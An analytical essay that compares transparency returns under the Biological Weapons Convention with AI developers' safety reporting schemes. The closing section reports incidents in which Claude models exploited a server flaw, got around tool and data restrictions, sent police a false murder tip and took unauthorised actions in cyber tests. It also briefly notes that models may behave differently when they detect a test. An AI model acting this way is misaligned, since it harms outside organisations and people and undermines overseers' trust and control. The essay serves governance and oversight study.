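Japan, however, told the same meeting that the measures provide "transparent evidence of each party's compliance". This goes too far if it means that a return can prove compliance. But if a state has described a laboratory in the same way for ten years, and its scientists' papers and foreign visitors' accounts match the description, a peaceful explanation of that laboratory becomes more credible. The reader still cannot tell from this evidence whether the state has a second laboratory that it has not mentioned.

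### Declarations that inspectors can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention legally requires states to make an initial declaration and then annual ones, and OPCW inspectors visit declared sites. Inspection gives a government a reason to get its figures right. Even without inspection, a government may fear embarrassment if its return contradicts what outsiders can see, though this fear gives it no reason to be accurate about what they cannot see. The Hamburg group's argument that states have no incentive to provide complete and correct data unless somebody verifies them is therefore a little too strong.

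The chemical system also depends on governments reading what others declare. Trapp reported that some states follow up on declarations through bilateral contacts, and that two review conferences had found the practice satisfactory. The legal duty to submit chemical declarations did not produce complete reporting by itself. States needed sustained persuasion and help to submit them, and Trapp expected the same if biological returns became mandatory. He also warned that governments already reluctant to publish their biological returns might become more guarded once these were formal declarations.

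The comparison with chemical weapons declarations has limits because states could declare actual chemical weapons, whereas biological reporting deals almost entirely with equipment and research that also have peaceful uses. Those drafting a biological protocol therefore had to decide which of many ordinary facilities states should declare.

In the 1996 papers of the BWC Ad Hoc Group, delegations generally agreed that mandatory declarations could usefully complement the voluntary CBMs. They expected declarations to make evasion harder and perhaps deter it, but thought declarations might need to be linked to other measures to be fully effective. Several governments were already testing such measures. Brazil and the United Kingdom ran a joint practice visit, Canada ran one at a defence research establishment, and Australia held a trial inspection of a production plant.

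The negotiators looked for "triggers", features that would oblige a state to declare a site. Biodefence work and BSL-4 laboratories were fairly easy to specify, but production plants were much harder. A broad definition could have covered food processors and makers of detergent additives, while a rule limited to vaccine plants working with listed agents could have missed other capable plants. Genetic modification was too common to be a trigger on its own, but a narrower test based on making a microbe more virulent might have been hard to define.

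One suggestion was that a state which had already reported past weapons programmes in its CBM return should only have to confirm that the information was accurate. This would have made an unchecked political statement part of a legal declaration. The negotiations stopped in 2001, and the parties were left with the voluntary returns.

### Useful record or false assurance

Returns are useful even without inspection. A dated statement of who owns a laboratory and what they do there gives other governments a baseline, so they can ask why a building has doubled in size without starting with an accusation. If evidence of a hidden programme later emerges, the government that submitted the return also has to explain the discrepancy. But so few delegations reported asking questions about returns that much of this value remains unrealised.

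The domestic benefits, which don't depend on anyone abroad reading the report, are better documented because many delegations described them to Shearer and colleagues. But these accounts come from people who work with those preparing the reports, and nobody has compared the benefits with what the same effort might achieve elsewhere.

The number of restricted returns makes it harder to argue that annual filing has created a habit of openness. Interviewees noted that states routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information in other forums, including evaluations of their readiness for health emergencies. Some governments may have chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it, and others may not know that their returns are restricted. Several delegations suggested letting states withhold particular forms and publish the rest, which would test how much of the secrecy is deliberate.

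Critics say that unchecked returns give false assurance, despite these benefits. The contents are unlikely to mislead many governments, because the 2024 poll suggests that few contact points read them. The greater danger is that a state gains credit merely for filing. Russia, one of the few states with an unbroken filing record, told the Working Group that it also provides more than the forms require, but an unbroken record is not evidence that the returns are accurate.

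Another objection is that work on CBMs distracts from verification. Shearer and colleagues found that this belief is common, as is the belief that a stalled verification debate prevents progress on CBMs. They reject both and argue that better returns could be a step towards a verification system and continue alongside it. Algeria and Switzerland also described CBMs and verification as mutually reinforcing.

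There is little historical support for the argument that work on CBMs distracts from negotiating verification. In the 1990s, the protocol talks may have delayed revision of the CBM forms. For two decades after 2001, the parties did not negotiate verification and changed the forms only slightly, so improving CBMs can hardly have used up the effort. Some governments might still have felt more pressure to negotiate if they had not had the returns to point to.

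Shearer and colleagues conclude that the CBMs have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, though they still think the measures are worth strengthening. That seems fair. The returns appear to help the governments that compile them carefully, and the few that read them with a particular question in mind, more than they build trust among the parties as a whole.

### The verification debate in 2026

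States parties are discussing verification again. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said in August 2026 that its main achievement was breaking a "21-year-old deadlock", according to a UN transcript. CBW Events found that by February 2026 there was a clear consensus in the Working Group that the Tenth Review Conference should set up a group on compliance and verification that any state party could join.

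The parties agreed much less about what this group should discuss. The chair's draft referred to "possible legally-binding measures", wording that the parties had chosen in 2022 to avoid prejudging the outcome. Some delegations replied that a verification system must be binding to be effective. Others thought that a binding core could have voluntary additions. The United States wanted to confine verification to Article I, which bans biological weapons, and Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Many delegations resisted, and some of them wanted verification to also cover the duty to cooperate in peaceful biology under Article X.

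In August the Netherlands led small-group talks on a compromise. In a UN transcript, the facilitator proposes broad topics taken from Article I: prohibited activities, agents and toxins including their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. CBW Events reports that delegations had provisionally accepted almost all of the list by the end of the August session. The list and the section on confidence-building both depend on agreement on the whole report in December. Bencini warned that without it the entire process "risks imploding".

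Success in December would lead to more talks, not inspections. Panama has suggested that the returns could contribute to the design of a verification system, either as declarations or as a guide to places inspectors might visit. To use the returns this way, the parties would have to agree on which facilities to declare and who may enter them. The first of these questions occupied the negotiators in 1996.

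## What the record implies for reporting by AI developers

### Who has drawn the comparison

Several writers on AI governance cite the BWC as a warning. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare it with four other arrangements covering nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and exports. Their main evidence against it is Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned its scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting, and conclude that international agreements on AI will need robust ways to detect violations.

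This evidence counts against the treaty more than against the annual returns, which did not exist for Biopreparat's first fourteen years. But Moscow has filed every year since 1987, so for about four years it submitted returns while running the programme. The forms had no question about weapons programmes at the time, so the Soviet Union could have answered every question truthfully without mentioning Biopreparat.

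Other papers look to nuclear arms control for a better model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* contrasts the BWC with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether states' declarations are correct and complete. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines three types of nuclear treaty and finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each has had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems had significant ones.

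Some authors propose confidence-building measures for AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks, joint testing exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and system cards, which are documents describing a model's uses, limits and test results. They argued that voluntary measures are quicker to agree than treaties, are easier to change, and can start small and grow into formal rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours such measures for military AI, arguing that formal arms control may be premature.

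Shoker and colleagues mistakenly list the BWC among treaties with third-party verification. The treaty's history offers little support for starting with small measures, because its confidence-building forms have changed little since 1991 and filing them never became a legal duty. Wasil and colleagues describe the forms only briefly and do not discuss how many states file them or who reads them. Any lessons for AI about participation or readership are therefore inferences that go beyond their paper's claims.

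### The schemes in late 2026

AI developers report under both voluntary commitments and laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will test models for severe risks and address those risks. Four more companies joined later. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected answers to a questionnaire based on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 drew up in 2023.

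The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose legal duties. The AI Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Foundation Model Transparency Index differs from the other schemes because academic researchers choose and score the companies.

| Scheme | Who reports | What, and to whom | Public? | Who checks | Penalty |
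|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies that signed | Safety framework, to the public | Yes, except sensitive details | Nobody | None |
| Hiroshima framework | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Yearly answers on risk management, to the OECD | Yes, in full | OECD, for completeness only | Removal from a list |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Risk documents and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Mostly not | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
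| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Frameworks and model reports, to the public; critical incidents and internal-use risk summaries, to the state | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies in 2025 | Information on 100 indicators, to the researchers | Yes | The researchers | A low score |

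Promises alone have produced incomplete reporting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline the original signatories had agreed to. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

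*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider spread, with IBM scoring 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not reflect only changes in the same firms' conduct.

### Counting one scheme

The OECD publishes every report under the Hiroshima framework with a date, so reports can be counted in the same way as BWC returns. Deciding how many companies ought to have filed is harder, because any developer, deployer or provider of advanced AI in an eligible jurisdiction may take part, which could mean thousands of organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that had pledged to take part by February 2025,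 which is a more useful starting point. The table compares that list with the OECD's register of reports up to 30 November 2026.

| The 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Published a report in 2025 | 13 |
| Published it by the 15 April deadline | 7 |
| Made it public in full | 13 |
| Published a new report in 2026 | 10 |
| Had the substance checked by the OECD | 0 |

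Five of the six late reports appeared within eight days of the deadline, and the companies may have submitted them on time. Amazon's appeared on 31 October. Amazon, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had no 2026 report on the register, although all three had pledged to file one. (One American entry in each year lacks a name. The count treats both as Google's, because Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, list Google among the 2025 filers.)

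These are good results for a voluntary scheme, but companies that pledge in advance are the most likely to file. Of the thirteen companies in the Transparency Index, five have ever filed a Hiroshima report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI filed in 2026. The eight that have never filed include Meta, Mistral and xAI, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are Chinese and may not be eligible.

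The yearly totals hide lapses, as they do for the BWC. The register has 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026, but nine of the 2025 filers did not file in 2026. Much of the growth came from small firms and companies that use AI without developing frontier models, including the Paris transport operator RATP. When the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the questionnaire in May, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November.

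### Who files, and on what

Every party to the BWC is expected to file, even if only a nil return, so anyone can identify those that do not. The Hiroshima framework has no list of organisations that ought to file, so nobody can calculate a participation rate or say that a particular company, such as Meta, is late. The AI laws define who must report, but a regulator still has to find out which companies meet the definition. The EU therefore requires a company to notify the Commission when its model reaches the threshold.

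No AI scheme makes much use of nil returns, though they would be most valuable for reporting incidents. If California receives no incident reports from a developer, the developer may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked for any. A periodic statement that the developer had searched a given number of records and found no incidents would help distinguish these cases and give a regulator a specific claim to check.

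The BWC's BSL-4 test is precise but misses risky research at lower containment levels. The AI laws use training computation as a similar test. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and SB 53 applies above 10^26. Developers can estimate how much computation they use, but a smaller model trained by better methods could be just as dangerous and fall below the threshold.

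The Hiroshima questionnaire began at the other extreme, with broad questions. Hersey (2025) reports in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. Bogen and colleagues' table lists Microsoft's 2025 report at 60 pages, that of Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea at 14, and Anthropic's at 10. Reports this different are hard to compare, although length is a poor measure of quality. The new version of the questionnaire has a simpler structure and separates questions for model developers from those for companies that build or deploy applications.

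### Who reads, sees and checks the reports

The BWC parties gave the ISU no mandate to analyse returns, and most contact points seldom read those of other countries. AI reporting has done better because at least one body, the OECD, reads companies' reports closely. The OECD (2025) analysed the first Hiroshima reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It planned another review of reports submitted by 1 September 2026. However, its analysis cannot establish whether companies did what they reported.

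The Transparency Index goes further by publicly scoring companies that do not cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports for the 2025 index, and the researchers wrote reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. An academic group could try the same for BWC parties that do not submit declarations, if their laboratories publish enough information.

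The BWC lets each state choose whether its return is public, and most returns are restricted. The OECD publishes every Hiroshima report in full but tells companies to leave out confidential information, so the reports omit the most sensitive facts. Under the EU's approach, the documents are fuller but mostly stay with the regulator.

Redaction offers a compromise. California lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from a published document, but the developer must describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would show the redacted text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. BWC parties cannot yet withhold part of a return in this way.

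The voluntary AI schemes most resemble the BWC in how they handle checking. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. Shoker and colleagues noted that system cards are also hard to check because developers often test a base model, while the public can use only a version with added safety training. An outsider who repeats the tests on the public version may therefore get different results even if the developer reported its own accurately.

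Some developers have invited outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through unauthorised actions at very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published an independent review by METR alongside it. No BWC party has to accept this much outside scrutiny. However, such reviews depend on the company's consent, whereas the EU's AI Office can require access.

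### Penalties

A BWC party that files nothing faces no penalty, and the parties have no agreed procedure for dealing with a false return. The OECD can remove a company from its Hiroshima list for missing a year, ignoring a request for more information, submitting inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. But the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would usually have to discover a false answer before the OECD could act on it.

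The laws have stronger penalties. The EU's fines could run to billions of euros for the largest companies. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for its main duties. A company might readily pay that to avoid an embarrassing disclosure, although a public lawsuit could cost it more than the fine. Either penalty gives a company a reason to be accurate only if it thinks someone might find its errors.

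### Where the analogy fails

Many small states, some with two-person ministries, don't file because they lack capacity, but this explains little about frontier developers, which spend billions on computing. Some of the smallest Hiroshima participants filed in both years, so Amazon's missing 2026 report can hardly be due to a staff shortage. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Training courses, the BWC's most promising remedy, would therefore do little to improve reporting by the largest developers, but legal duties and public comparison should do more.

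Legal duties are also easier to impose on companies than on states. A legislature can bind a developer that objects, whereas BWC returns would become legally binding only if states agreed by consensus. This advantage is smaller across borders, since California cannot easily compel a laboratory in China to report. Governments that want assurance about one another's military AI would face much the same problem as the parties to the BWC.

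Trade secrets make disclosure harder for AI developers. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection of the BWC verification protocol in 2001 partly to similar concerns about proprietary information. An AI developer's most valuable secrets may be its model's design and training methods, which an inspector might also want to see. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing it, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), earlier work on one such technique did not keep the model's architecture private.

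The speed of change in AI is the greater difficulty for fixed forms. A BSL-4 laboratory may look much the same for a decade, so a form from 1991 can still describe it. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026, two revisions in April and another in May, followed by version 3.4. A yearly report could describe rules that the company had already replaced several times. Annual forms are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for safety decisions and how staff can raise concerns. Developers should report on models when they release them, as California requires, and on incidents after they occur.

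AI developers may be easier to check than states in one respect. A visitor to a laboratory can see its equipment but not how its owners intend to use it. An outside tester with access to a model can observe what it does under chosen conditions, and others with the same access can repeat the test. The tester may still miss rare behaviour, and a model may act differently when it detects a test.

### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

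Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published several accounts of its models' misconduct in the second half of 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-access tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the effects minimal, and withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

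One agency, the Philadelphia police, soon identified itself. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to devise and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

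Self-reporting was valuable in this case because the police would probably never have learned otherwise that an AI model had written the tip. But Anthropic decided which cases to describe, how serious they were and how much detail to give, and the public learned about the delay from the police. BWC returns have the same weakness, and a state that doubts another's return has no equivalent of the Philadelphia police to supply the missing details.

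California's deadline would probably not have prevented the delay. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the law's definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so a false tip is unlikely to qualify. The 15 days also start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records less thoroughly will have fewer incidents to report.

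An earlier case shows that a developer's disclosure can omit incidents its search missed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Preparing evidence for outside reviewers had exposed the gap before they received the files.

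On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The Institute had run the tests itself, so it could publish this count without waiting for the developer. Anthropic's own detailed explanation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed eleven weeks later, on 23 October, alongside an independent report.
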